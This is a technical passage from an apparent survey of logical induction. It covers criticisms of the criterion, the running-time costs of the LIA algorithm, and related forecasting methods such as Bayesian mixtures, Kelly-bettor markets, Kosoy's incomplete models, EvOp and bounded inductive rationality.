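Critics also object that no program can compute when the price of an arbitrary theorem will be close to $1. Defenders had pointed out that much of computer science and statistics consists of asymptotic results, many of which are useful. The critics reply that an asymptotic result is encouraging only if methods that satisfy it usually work well at realistic sizes too. If a problem provably has no efficient solution, an exponential-time algorithm for it gives no reason to expect good performance in practice. They believe logical induction is in a similar position, except that the time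 by which a theorem's price will be close to $1 is uncomputable, not just slow to compute.

They also compare a faster version of LIA to a fast randomized program that answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 1/2 + 2^(−100). The majority answer over enough runs is almost certainly right, but this takes about 2^200 runs. The faster LIA might likewise compute each day's prices quickly but never get through enough days for them to become accurate.

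The theorems about timely prices do not fully answer this criticism, because they too guarantee only that a pattern holds from some unknown day on. But the criticism is not a reason to prefer another method of judging arbitrary sentences, since uncomputable deadlines are not specific to logical inductors. It also does not apply to sentences that the deductive process is certain to decide.

Some defenders are more interested in forecasting observable events than in formal logic. The critics answer that slow convergence is, if anything, a greater problem in forecasting. But a forecaster often learns the outcome soon after making the forecast, which makes a limit on the number of errors more informative. Vanessa Kosoy has developed a theory of forecasting that applies the idea of a market of traders.

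### Levin's universal search

A method can try all programs and still have a bound on its running time. Leonid Levin described one in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. His *universal search* runs all programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks every output. If an ℓ-bit program takes t steps to find a solution, including the time to check it, the search succeeds within about 2^ℓ·t steps.

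If a 20-bit program takes one second, the search takes at most about 12 days. For a 100-bit program, the slowdown can reach a factor of about 10^30, which makes the search useless in practice. But this limit depends only on the program's length, not on the size of the number to be factored.

LIA's list of programs is therefore not in itself the problem. Like Levin's search, LIA has an explicit bound that depends on a program's weight. Levin's search can check each answer immediately, so its bound limits time. LIA's bound limits only winnings, which settlement delays can spread over any number of days. Levin's search can also wait until it finds a correct answer, whereas a market has to publish prices every day.

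Universal search also shows that an inefficient algorithm may tell us little about efficient ones. If any program can find truth values that make a given logical formula true, in polynomial time and whenever such values exist, then Levin's search can too. Levin could write down the search without knowing whether such a program exists, and writing it down did not answer that question.

### Three different claims

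The arguments against logical induction concern three easily confused claims: that the criterion is too weak to define good reasoning, that LIA is a bad reasoner, and that LIA's existence is no evidence that a practical algorithm of the same kind exists.

The criterion can't define good reasoning by itself, because it doesn't restrict what a logical inductor believes up to any finite time. *Logical Induction* presents it as only part of a definition. A logical inductor can also give bad guidance forever. The post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 each day and uses a logical inductor to estimate what it would receive in each case. With some logical inductors, the agent always takes the $5.

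This can happen because the agent never tests its estimate for the $10. Suppose that on day n the sentence "the agent takes the $10" costs 2^(−n) dollars, and "the agent takes the $10 and receives nothing" costs 0.9·2^(−n). The agent then gives itself a 90% chance of receiving nothing if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. The second sentence is false, but a trader that sells one share of it every day earns less than $1 in total. To earn more, the trader would have to sell more and more shares, and its possible losses before the bets settle would grow without limit. So the market can keep making this error without violating the criterion.

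A good reasoner may not need to meet the criterion either. No polynomial-time algorithm can be a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, so every algorithm that fast fails in some way that the criterion forbids. The critics suspect that good results in a reasonable time may require allowing such failures.

None of this shows that LIA reasons badly, because an algorithm that meets a weak standard may also meet a stronger one. The case against LIA has to rest on how it is constructed. For example, its weights can let a bad early trader outbid a good later one for millions of days. Ordering the traders better and choosing better weights would reduce this problem, and the critics do not rule out that a faster version with a well-chosen order could perform well.

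The defenders use a comparison with neural networks to argue that a practical algorithm may exist. Statistical learning theory guarantees that choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data works, given enough data and a finite VC dimension. For neural networks, finding that hypothesis is intractable in general. In practice people use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, and it works well for reasons nobody fully understands. Logical inductors may likewise have efficient counterparts for a large class of natural problems.

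This shows that a practical counterpart is possible, but the evidence for gradient descent came from using it. The critics accept that LIA's way of combining traders might inspire useful algorithms. They say they would have thought so from the construction alone, and that the proof that LIA withstands every efficient trader did not make them more optimistic. The proof does answer the worry that sentences such as χ make the criterion impossible to satisfy, but it doesn't show how much of the criterion an efficient algorithm could preserve.

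*When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, by nostalgebraist, raises a more general doubt about idealised reasoners such as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and logically omniscient Bayesians. A real reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, and nostalgebraist expects that properly accounting for this will make theories of idealised reasoners irrelevant or useless. The objection applies less to LIA than to AIXI because LIA is computable, but LIA still needs far more computing time than the traders it has to withstand.

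In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from the individual steps people take when making uncertain estimates. One such step is to assume that the average of a product XY is the average of X times the average of Y, unless there is a specific reason to think X and Y are correlated. They observe that this kind of reasoning is common and often successful but has no formal theory, and they propose one that does not rely on a market.

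## What the algorithm costs to run

Garrabrant and colleagues designed LIA to make the proof clear rather than to run quickly. Each day, it runs the traders' programs, limits their bets and searches for prices. Much of the computation comes from the simple methods used for these steps, but some of it may be unavoidable.

### Running the traders

On day n, TradingFirm runs the programs of n traders. Each trader's time limit is a polynomial in n, but the list includes polynomials of every degree, so no single polynomial bounds them all. Suppose trader k may use n^k steps on day n. On day 10, the ten traders may use 10 + 10² + … + 10^10 steps, or about 11 billion. On day 20, the total is about 10^26.

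Listing the traders in a different order can require far less computation. If the first trader with a limit of n^d comes at position 2^d, no trader used through day 20 has a limit above n⁴, and the twenty traders need at most 3.2 million steps on day 20. MarketMaker's list of rational prices can also be in any order, so an acceptable price could come first or after 10^100 unacceptable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call LIA's running time "underspecified", and no bound on it holds for every version of LIA.

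Stopping the list at some trader N would give all the limits a common degree, but the result would generally not meet the logical induction criterion. The argument about χ_n rules out a polynomial running time for any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. It still allows a running time of n^(log n), and LIA could keep the total running time of its traders within that bound by adding each one later. So the argument does not explain LIA's exponential running time, which comes from Budgeter and MarketMaker.

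### Finding a trader's largest loss

Budgeter has to know how much a trader could lose in any plausible world. If the trader has traded m different sentences since it started, there are up to 2^m ways to make them true or false. For a trader that bets on one new sentence a day, 2^m is about a billion on day 30 and about 2 × 10^90 on day 300.

Budgeter must also decide which of these assignments are plausible. Suppose a trader has bet on φ and ψ, and D_n contains "if φ then θ" and "if θ then ψ". No plausible world makes φ true and ψ false, but to discover this by trial, Budgeter has to test both truth values of θ. With 100 such intermediate sentences, there are 2^100 combinations. Deciding whether any combination is consistent with D_n is the *satisfiability problem*, which is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check,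 and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Modern satisfiability solvers handle many large cases quickly without trying every combination, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

The problem is hard even if D_n is empty. Suppose a trader sells one share of each of a thousand sentences such as "φ_3 or not φ_17 or φ_42". It loses most in the world that makes the largest number of them true, and finding that world is also NP-hard. Budgeter could avoid the calculation by assuming that every share the trader bought is worthless and every share it sold will pay $1. But Budgeter would then eventually stop the trader that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, even though that trader never risks anything. Without such traders, the market would lose its protection against these pricing errors.

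The number of budgets also adds to the running time. TradingFirm computes a separate trade for every whole-dollar budget up to a number C that exceeds any possible loss. C can be enormous because traders may define intermediate values in their formulas. A trader that defines v_1 = 2, v_2 = v_1·v_1, v_3 = v_2·v_2 and so on can order 2^512 shares after ten lines, and TradingFirm would then need more than 10^154 versions of this one trader. Using budgets of $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on would reduce this to about 500 versions, and the proof would still work if the weights fell fast enough.

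### Thirty sentences

Suppose the combined order for one day involves 30 sentences, and MarketMaker tries prices in steps of one cent. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are 101^30, or about 1.3 × 10^60, price lists. For each list, MarketMaker computes the trader's gain under all 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) truth assignments. The total is about 1.4 × 10^69 calculations, which would take about 5 × 10^43 years at 10^18 per second.

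MarketMaker can find the worst case for each sentence separately, without going through the truth assignments, because it allows for impossible assignments too. If the trader buys x shares at price p, its largest gain is x(1 − p), and if it sells x shares, its largest gain is xp. Adding up the largest gains for all 30 sentences gives the largest total gain, so MarketMaker needs 30 calculations instead of a billion. Budgeter can't use this shortcut, since the worst cases for different sentences may not be possible together.

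The number of price lists is harder to reduce. Steps of one cent soon become too coarse, because MarketMaker allows a gain of only 2^−n on day n. If the largest gain never changes by more than the largest change in any price, steps of 2^−29 dollars are fine enough on day 30, but they give about 10^262 price lists. The proof only requires the permitted gains to add up to a finite amount, so MarketMaker could allow 1/n² instead. Steps of 1/450 of a dollar would then be enough on day 30, which gives about 10^80 lists. The count still grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

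### Halving the range

When there is only one sentence to price, MarketMaker can avoid this search by repeatedly halving the range of prices, as in defensive forecasting. After checking the prices 0 and 1, it tries the midpoint, then keeps the upper half if the trader buys there and the lower half if the trader sells.

For example, suppose a trader buys 0.5 − p² shares at price p on day 10, when the permitted gain is 1/1,024 of a dollar. The trader buys at a price of 0 and sells at a price of 1, so MarketMaker repeatedly halves the interval between them, trying 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. The eighth midpoint, 0.70703125, is acceptable, which makes ten prices tried, including the two ends. If MarketMaker tried fractions in order of their denominators, it would first succeed with 12/17, the 93rd price. Each further day adds about one halving but roughly doubles the number of fractions to try.

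Halving also works for several sentences if the order for each depends only on its own price. It can fail when the orders depend on each other's prices. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of ψ, and suppose a trader buys 2q − 1 shares of φ and 1 − 2p shares of ψ. If q is 0, the trader sells φ whatever its price, so p must be 0. The trader then buys ψ whatever its price, so q must be 1. It then buys φ, so p must be 1, and then sells ψ, so q must be 0 again. Adjusting one price at a time repeats this cycle forever, although the trader would make no trades if p and q were both 1/2.

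### Prices as equilibria of games

This trader's orders come from a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins $1 if the sides match, and the second wins $1 if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first expects to win q dollars with heads and 1 − q with tails, so the advantage of heads is 2q − 1, which is the number of shares of φ that the trader buys. If the first player shows heads with probability p, the second player's advantage from heads is 1 − 2p. At p = q = 0.5, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so these prices are a Nash equilibrium of the game.

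Any game in which each player has two options can be turned into a trader. Each player is assigned a sentence, whose price is the probability that the player chooses the first option. The trader's order for that sentence is the first option's advantage over the second. A player who switches from probability V_i to a definite choice W_i gains T_i(V)·(W_i − V_i), which is one term of the sum that MarketMaker keeps small. A fast method of finding prices for any trader would therefore also be a fast method of finding approximate equilibria for these games.

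Nobody knows a fast method for finding approximate equilibria or approximate Brouwer fixed points. Both problems are complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution because a path through a finite graph must end somewhere. A fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, describe a general problem that includes MarketMaker's. Given a function F on a convex set, a *variational inequality* asks for a point x in the set such that

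F(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0

for every point x′ in the set. If the set is the cube of possible prices and F is the trader's order with its sign reversed, this is the condition in the fixed point lemma. The approximate problem replaces 0 by −ε, and MarketMaker solves it with ε = 2^−n. Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard even for a linear F and a constant ε, under plausible assumptions about complexity. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) also derives PPAD-hardness from the problem of finding Nash equilibria. Since traders in LIA may use any linear formula, neither the restrictions on their formulas nor a larger permitted gain makes MarketMaker's general problem easy.

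Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989, without relying on unproved assumptions, that a method which can only evaluate a function at chosen points may need exponentially many evaluations to find an approximate fixed point. MarketMaker's exhaustive search is such a method. But MarketMaker has the trader's formula, so a better algorithm could examine that formula directly, and the 1989 result would not apply to it.

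These results don't prove that LIA's own price problems are hard, because they concern the worst case over all traders, and LIA only has to find prices for the orders that TradingFirm produces. A trader on the list might encode a hard game every day, but other traders would bet on the same sentences, and the first trader might run out of money.

Faster methods exist for many cases. Herbert Scarf described one in 1967 that follows a path through neighbouring cells of a grid, so it can often find an approximate fixed point without visiting most of the grid. MarketMaker could try such a method first, check the proposed prices by adding up the largest gain on each sentence, and use exhaustive search if the method failed. The result would still be a logical inductor.

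### Drawing prices at random

Zhang and colleagues make the problem easier by asking for a probability distribution over points, so that the inequality only has to hold on average. In a market, this would mean drawing the day's prices at random from a published distribution, and the trader's average gain would be at most ε in every world. If F is quick to evaluate, they can find such a distribution in time polynomial in the number of sentences and log(1/ε). Their more practical method takes time polynomial in 1/ε, so its running time is exponential in n if ε = 2^−n but not if ε = 1/n².

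The prices drawn may be much worse than the trader's average gain suggests. One solution to the coin game sets each price to $0 or $1 by a separate coin toss. If φ and ψ are both true, the trader gains $1 when p = 0 and q = 1, loses $1 when p = 1 and q = 0, and breaks even otherwise. Its average gain is zero, but none of the prices resembles a sensible probability. The criterion would also have to allow for traders that are merely lucky. As with Vovk's randomized forecasts, the guarantee would not cover sentences like χ. Budgeter's calculations would still be slow, so TradingFirm's order might be slow to evaluate.

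### Restricting the traders

LIA's construction works for any class of traders that a program can list, such as the linear-time traders that Garrabrant and colleagues mention. If trader k may use kn steps on day n, the thousand traders active on day 1,000 need about 500 million steps in total, which is manageable. But these traders can still bet on hundreds of related sentences, so computing their largest losses and finding acceptable prices may take exponential time.

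The market would also lose some of its guarantees, or at least the existing proofs of them. The traders that enforce coherence in the limit need time proportional to log n, so they would still qualify. But the convergence trader writes out 3n + 2 equations on day n, and the day numbers in them have about log n digits, so this takes slightly more than linear time.

The non-dogmatism trader takes time proportional to n³ log n, but it could skip every day except days 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. On day k⁴ it would write out only its kth trade, which takes about k³ log k steps. If the price of an undecidable sentence tended to zero, it would also do so on these days, so the trader could still exploit the market. This does not work for convergence, because the price could swing on the skipped days.

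Linear-time traders would also recognise some patterns later. If φ_n takes n² steps to write out, a linear-time trader can't bet on φ_n on day n, but it can on day n². Much of the difference is therefore in time scale, as it is with exponential-time traders.

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest limiting traders to piecewise-linear formulas. This would exclude the order 0.5 − p², which has an irrational fixed point. If the combined order were piecewise linear with rational coefficients, MarketMaker could always find rational prices at which the trader gains exactly nothing. Budgeter would have to change, because it divides by quantities that depend on today's prices. Finding prices would still be hard in general, since linear orders can encode hard games.

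*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) concerns a restriction that does make the problem easier. In a market, the Minty condition holds if there is a fixed list of share values at which the trader never loses money, whatever the prices. A trader that buys 0.8 − p shares at price p meets the condition if each share is valued at 80 cents. The trader that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" meets it if both have the same value.

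A trader that enforces introspection might treat ψ_n as worth $1 when the price of φ_n is between 60 and 70 cents, and as worthless when the price is well outside that range, so no fixed value of ψ_n fits both cases. A market that excluded such traders might never learn its own prices. Even if each trader's order fit one set of fixed values, their combined order might not, because traders could value the same shares differently. For a few simple betting rules, a formula gives the market's prices directly, without a search.

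### Software

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is working code that accompanies a guide to logical induction for software engineers. It follows LIA closely and is written for simplicity rather than efficiency. It enumerates possible worlds and searches through rational prices, so it is practical only for small examples.

The main simplification is that the user supplies a trader with each update, so the program does not have to list every efficient trader. The prices are therefore protected only against the traders the user has chosen. To obtain a logical inductor, the user would have to keep supplying traders forever, so that every efficient one eventually joined. The user also supplies observed sentences one at a time, in place of a deductive process that proves theorems. These sentences combine named statements, such as "the sky is blue", with "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

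The published example runs two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of $0, although the first sentence implies the second. The second update swaps the two prices. LIA permits inconsistent prices like the first pair on early days.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more ambitious experiment, which would use a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find nearly stable prices for a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders in a limited domain. The sum of the largest gains on each sentence is a natural quantity to minimise, since it is never negative and is zero exactly at the fixed points. Gradient descent could get stuck at prices where the sum is still too high, but the program would detect this. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether the resulting prices would follow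 logical patterns in practice.

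## Forecasting algorithms with explicit error bounds

LIA has to search for prices because its traders' orders depend on those prices. It also has to consider many plausible worlds at once because bets can stay open for any length of time. Neither problem arises if forecasters state a probability for one event at a time and learn the outcome before the next forecast. Combining their forecasts then takes little computation, and the total error has an explicit bound at every step.

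### Mixtures of forecasters

A forecaster's *logarithmic loss* on an event is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Over a sequence of events, the losses add up to ln(1/P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

A Bayesian mixture gives each forecaster k an initial weight w_k, with weights that add up to 1, and gives every sequence the probability w_1·P_1 + w_2·P_2 + …. This sum is at least w_k·P_k for every k, so the mixture's total loss L and forecaster k's total loss L_k satisfy

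L ≤ L_k + ln(1/w_k).

As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains, this bound holds for every forecaster in the pool and every finite sequence, with no assumption about where the outcomes come from. If forecaster 20 has a weight of 2^−20, the mixture's total loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most 13.9, however many events there have been. If forecaster 20 is always certain and always right, the mixture can give the true outcome a probability below 90% at most 131 times.

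With K forecasters, each round requires running all K and then doing about K multiplications and additions. However, the inequality does not determine the forecasts. For any two universal mixtures in Solomonoff's theory, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although their total losses differ by at most a constant.

### A market of Kelly bettors

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a simple betting market computes the same mixture. Each bettor assigns a probability p to the next event and bets by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. At a price m below p, the bettor spends (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on shares in the event. At a price above p, it stakes (m − p)/m of its wealth on the opposite outcome. If the bettors' wealth adds up to $1, their orders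 balance when the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. The market can therefore calculate the price directly, without searching for a fixed point.

Suppose bettor A has 25 cents and believes that the event has a probability of 80%, while bettor B has 75 cents and believes 40%. The price is 0.25·0.8 + 0.75·0.4 = 0.5. A stakes 60% of its wealth on the event, and B stakes 20% of its wealth against it. Both stakes are 15 cents, so the winner gains 15 cents from the loser:

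| | Belief | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $0.25 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| B | 40% | $0.75 | $0.60 | $0.90 |
| Price | | $0.50 | $0.56 next round | $0.44 next round |

The last row assumes that both bettors' beliefs stay the same for the next event. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m, which is how Bayes' rule would update the probability that this bettor is right. The loss bound follows because total wealth stays at $1. After any number of rounds, bettor k has w_k·e^(L − L_k) dollars, where w_k is its initial wealth, L is the market's total loss and L_k is the bettor's total loss. This cannot exceed $1, so L − L_k is at most ln(1/w_k).

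In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave each of 100 bettors one cent and a random, fixed belief about the probability of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, bettors whose beliefs were near 2/3 had the most money. The price closely followed the observed frequency only because money moved between bettors.

### How this differs from LIA

If bettor k in a Bayesian mixture starts with 2^−k dollars, it can multiply its wealth by at most 2^k, so the logarithm of its wealth can grow by at most 0.69k. LIA's limit of 3·2^(k+b) dollars for a trader with a budget of b lets the logarithm reach about 1.1 + 0.69(k + b). Both limits grow linearly in k. At 90 cents a share, trader 20 can win about 150 times in LIA if it reinvests, compared with 131 in the mixture. LIA's limit on errors is therefore about as good as a Bayesian's, if we count settled bets.

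But LIA's traders can place bets that these bettors can't. For example, a trader might bet that φ and "not not φ" are equivalent without betting on whether φ is true. Its belief about each sentence is then the price of the other. A market that includes this trader can't set prices by averaging fixed beliefs, because the trader's beliefs depend on those prices, so it has to find a fixed point again.

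A market of bettors with fixed beliefs can fail to converge on self-referential sentences. Suppose two bettors believe 40% and 90% in every round, and each event is a sentence like χ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The loss bound still holds, because it covers every possible sequence of outcomes. But whenever the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and money moves to the bettor who believes 90%, which raises the next price. Once the price reaches 50 cents, the sentence is false and money moves back, which lowers the price. The price keeps swinging, eventually between about 42 and 58 cents, while a logical inductor's price would approach 50. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above could make unlimited profits in this market.

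The loss bound also doesn't guarantee that the market's probabilities are consistent with logical relationships. A weighted average of coherent beliefs is coherent, but bettors with limited computing power may all hold incoherent beliefs.

### Patterns in part of a sequence

Suppose the bits of a sequence come in pairs, and the second bit of each pair repeats the first. If the first bits are unpredictable, every forecaster has a large total loss, so comparing total losses is a poor way to judge how well the mixture predicts the second bits.

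A Kelly market can avoid this problem by letting bettors abstain. A bettor that stakes nothing keeps its wealth, and the price is the weighted average of the other bettors' beliefs. The wealth argument then limits the market's extra loss over the rounds in which a given bettor takes part. If a bettor with 2^−20 dollars bets only on the second bits, and always correctly, the market's total loss on those bits is at most 13.9. (At least one bettor has to take part in every round, or there is no price.)

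Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study how well Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, which has no abstaining forecasters, predicts bits that a computable pattern determines when the other bits are arbitrary. The error on each predicted bit is the probability given to the wrong value. For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, they prove that the squared errors add up to at most a constant times k⁴·4^k, which is about 10^17 times the constant when k = 20. They don't know whether a bound that is polynomial in k is possible. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors has no upper limit, although it can grow very slowly.

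The bound is much better for classification, in which a rule determines a label for each input. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of separating black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule is simple but any realistic probability distribution over films is extremely complicated. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³·(log k)⁴, however complicated the films are. These bounds apply to an ideal forecaster that cannot be computed.

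### Incomplete models

An abstaining bettor must either give the next event a definite probability or make no prediction about it. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows weaker claims. An *incomplete model* is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations that contains every weighted average of its members. The model is true if the actual distribution is in the set. For example, if observations are numbers from 0 to 3, one model might contain every distribution in which all observations are odd, whatever the probabilities of 1 and 3. Another might contain every distribution in which each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 10%. This model would be true of a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

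Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. The forecasts can also cover later observations, over a period chosen in advance. The proof assigns to each model a set of gamblers whose bets are favourable if the model is true. It then uses a dominance theorem: for any list of gamblers, there is a forecaster against which no gambler can win without limit unless its possible losses are also unlimited.

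The proof of the dominance theorem applies budgets and weights to the gamblers as TradingFirm does. The forecaster then gives positive probability only to outcomes for which their combined bet pays the most. For example, if the bet pays $3 when the observation is 0 or 1 and $1 when it is 2, the forecast gives 2 a probability of zero. The price of the bet is its expected payoff, which is then $3, so the gamblers cannot gain, whatever the outcome. Because the bet can depend on the forecast, the proof again uses a fixed point theorem to show that such a forecast exists.

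The same proof limits the gamblers' winnings at every finite time. Kosoy uses weights that fall slowly, in proportion to 1/k² for the kth gambler and 1/c³ for a budget of c dollars. All the gamblers together can then lose at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71. If gambler k is never down by as much as b dollars, budgets above b leave its bets unchanged. The combined gain is never positive, so after gambler k joins, it can win at most

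2.71·k² / (1/(b + 1)³ + 1/(b + 2)³ + …)

dollars. For k = 20 and b = 1, this is about $5,400. Suppose gambler 20 bets that the second bit of each pair repeats the first, and reinvests nearly all its winnings. If the pattern is real, the forecast can give it a probability below 90% at most about 80 times when the second bit is due. This limit has no exponential factor like the one for the universal semimeasure. But as in LIA, the errors can be far apart, because the gamblers in the convergence proof wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled before betting again.

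Kosoy does not analyse the running time. An informal note, *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, describes the method as a generalisation of Bayesian inference that seems qualitatively harder to compute. The method's forecasts obey the laws of probability from the first day because each one is a probability distribution over sequences. The method has no deductive process, so if the observations are truth values of mathematical sentences, the logical relationships between them have to come from the incomplete models on the list.

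*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a Bayesian mixture to obtain an explicit bound for incomplete models that give only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the next bit. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, so the mixture can include forecasters that refer to the mixture's own predictions. If such an incomplete model is true, the mixture's expected total logarithmic loss is at most a model-dependent constant above that of a forecaster that stays within the limits. But no program can implement a reflective oracle, so this method has no running time to compare with LIA's.

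### Forecasts with growing delays

Mixtures can handle a bounded delay. If each outcome takes at most 99 rounds to arrive, we can run 100 mixtures and use them in turn, so that each one receives the outcome of its last forecast before making another. The excess loss is then at most 100·ln(1/w_k), or about 1,386 for a weight of 2^−20. If the delays keep growing, no fixed number of mixtures is enough.

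*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that the usual measure of success, *average regret*, then fails too. Average regret is how much more a forecaster has lost per forecast than the best forecaster in the pool. In the paper's example, forecasters must predict the first of a series of fair coins once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, before seeing how that coin landed. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster that is always certain of heads has a squared error of 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

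Suppose the first five coins land tails and the sixth lands heads. The gambler is wrong about the first 11,111 forecasts and right about the next 100,000, so its total loss is 11,111. The forecaster that always says 50% has a total loss of about 27,778. Its average regret is 0.15, although no forecaster could have known better. Its average regret is also high whenever a later coin lands heads. If the pool also contains a gambler that is always certain of tails, every forecasting method has high average regret infinitely often, because avoiding it would require guessing every coin correctly.

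Giving later forecasts less weight would solve the problem for these coins, since each block of forecasts could count equally. But the same weights would fail if the kth coin appeared 10^(10^k) times. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) describes another adjustment, in which a single learner knows which outcomes are missing and adapts its learning rate by assuming the worst about them. But no method, including this one, can make average regret vanish in the coin example.

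The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, called EvOp, instead compares forecasters on a small selection of their forecasts. For two forecasters i and j and a whole number m, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a round in which their forecasts differ by more than 1/m.
2. It waits until the outcome of that round arrives and records both losses.
3. It looks for the next such round and repeats the process.

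The relative score of forecaster i against forecaster j is the sum of i's losses minus j's losses, with a small deduction for each comparison. EvOp adds i − j − m to this score, which favours forecasters near the start of the list. It then copies the forecaster whose highest score against any other forecaster is lowest.

In the coin example, this allows at most one comparison per coin, so the gambler cannot recover by being right many times about the same coin. The gambler's expected loss is 0.5 per comparison and the 50% forecaster's is 0.25, so the gambler falls behind by about a quarter of a point per coin (slightly less after the deduction). But falling ten points behind takes about 40 coins, or more than 10^39 rounds.

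The main theorem is that if some forecaster on the list makes optimal predictions on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions converge to them on that subsequence with probability 1. The theorem requires that every outcome this forecaster predicts is eventually revealed. EvOp isn't guaranteed to match the best forecaster on the list if that forecaster isn't optimal.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a finite-time bound only for a finite list of forecasters. Let g(n) be a round by which the nth outcome has arrived, and let h(n) be a round by which the optimal forecaster and any given rival have again differed noticeably after round n. To reduce its probability of failure to p, EvOp needs the number of rounds reached by starting at 1 and applying the function h(g(n)) repeatedly, a number of times proportional to log(1/p). This number of rounds is a power of 1/p if h(g(n)) is 10n, and a tower of exponents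 whose height grows with log(1/p) if h(g(n)) is 2^n. They say that even calling these bounds "weak" is an understatement. Growing delays weaken the bounds, just as they weaken LIA's limit on winnings.

With K forecasters and squared error, EvOp considers at most about K²·n scores on round n, so it runs in polynomial time if the forecasters do. It does not need a fixed point. But it makes a single prediction for each outcome, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no reason to expect that its probabilities for a statement and its negation will add up to 1. Their theorem also concerns random outcomes. Applying it to computations would require a definition of sequences that look random to forecasters with limited computing power, and they leave that definition open.

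### Bounded inductive rationality

Choosing between actions adds another difficulty, because an agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* considers an agent that, in each round, estimates its reward and then receives one between 0 and 1. Its criterion requires that the agent not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must also keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without bound.

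The agent meets this criterion by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the smaller of the reward it promises and its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.9 but has a wealth of only 0.3, while another promises 0.5 and has a wealth of 2. They bid 0.3 and 0.5, so the second wins, and if the reward is 0.6, its wealth rises to 2.1. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again.

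This solves the problem of the agent that always takes $5 because it never tests its low estimate for $10. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a $10 payoff is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent therefore takes the $10 in nearly every round.

The auction only needs to find the largest of finitely many bids, so if every hypothesis runs in time O(g(t)) on round t, the agent can run in time O(g(t)·q(t)), where q can grow to infinity as slowly as we like. The agent generally cannot run in time O(g(t)), because a hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

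The theorems about rewards concern the limit, but the construction also gives explicit bounds. The agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance it has paid out. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i on round n, this is less than 24 after a million rounds. If a hypothesis always keeps its promises, its wealth never falls. Once its allowance has added up to 1, it can therefore always bid what it promises, and the agent's estimate is at least that high from then on. For hypothesis 20, the allowance can take about 10^175 rounds to add up to 1 if it starts only after round 20.

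A larger allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the requirements and reduces the wait to about 42,000 rounds. The total overestimation after a million rounds can then reach about 3,290, or about 0.003 per round. So if hypothesis 20 always yields at least the fixed reward it promises, the agent's average reward over the first million rounds is at most 0.05 below that promise. An explicit deadline is possible because every reward arrives immediately. A hypothesis whose rewards meet its promises only on average, such as one that bets on apparently random digits of π, has no such deadline.

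The criterion does not require low regret. Suppose one option pays 0.5 and another pays 1 if the agent chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that learns to take the 0.5 every time has a regret of 0.5 per round, although it would have received nothing by choosing the other option. Minimising regret can also reduce the reward. Suppose an agent chooses option A with probability p, where A pays 0.25 + p/2 and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes B has no regret but receives only 0.25.

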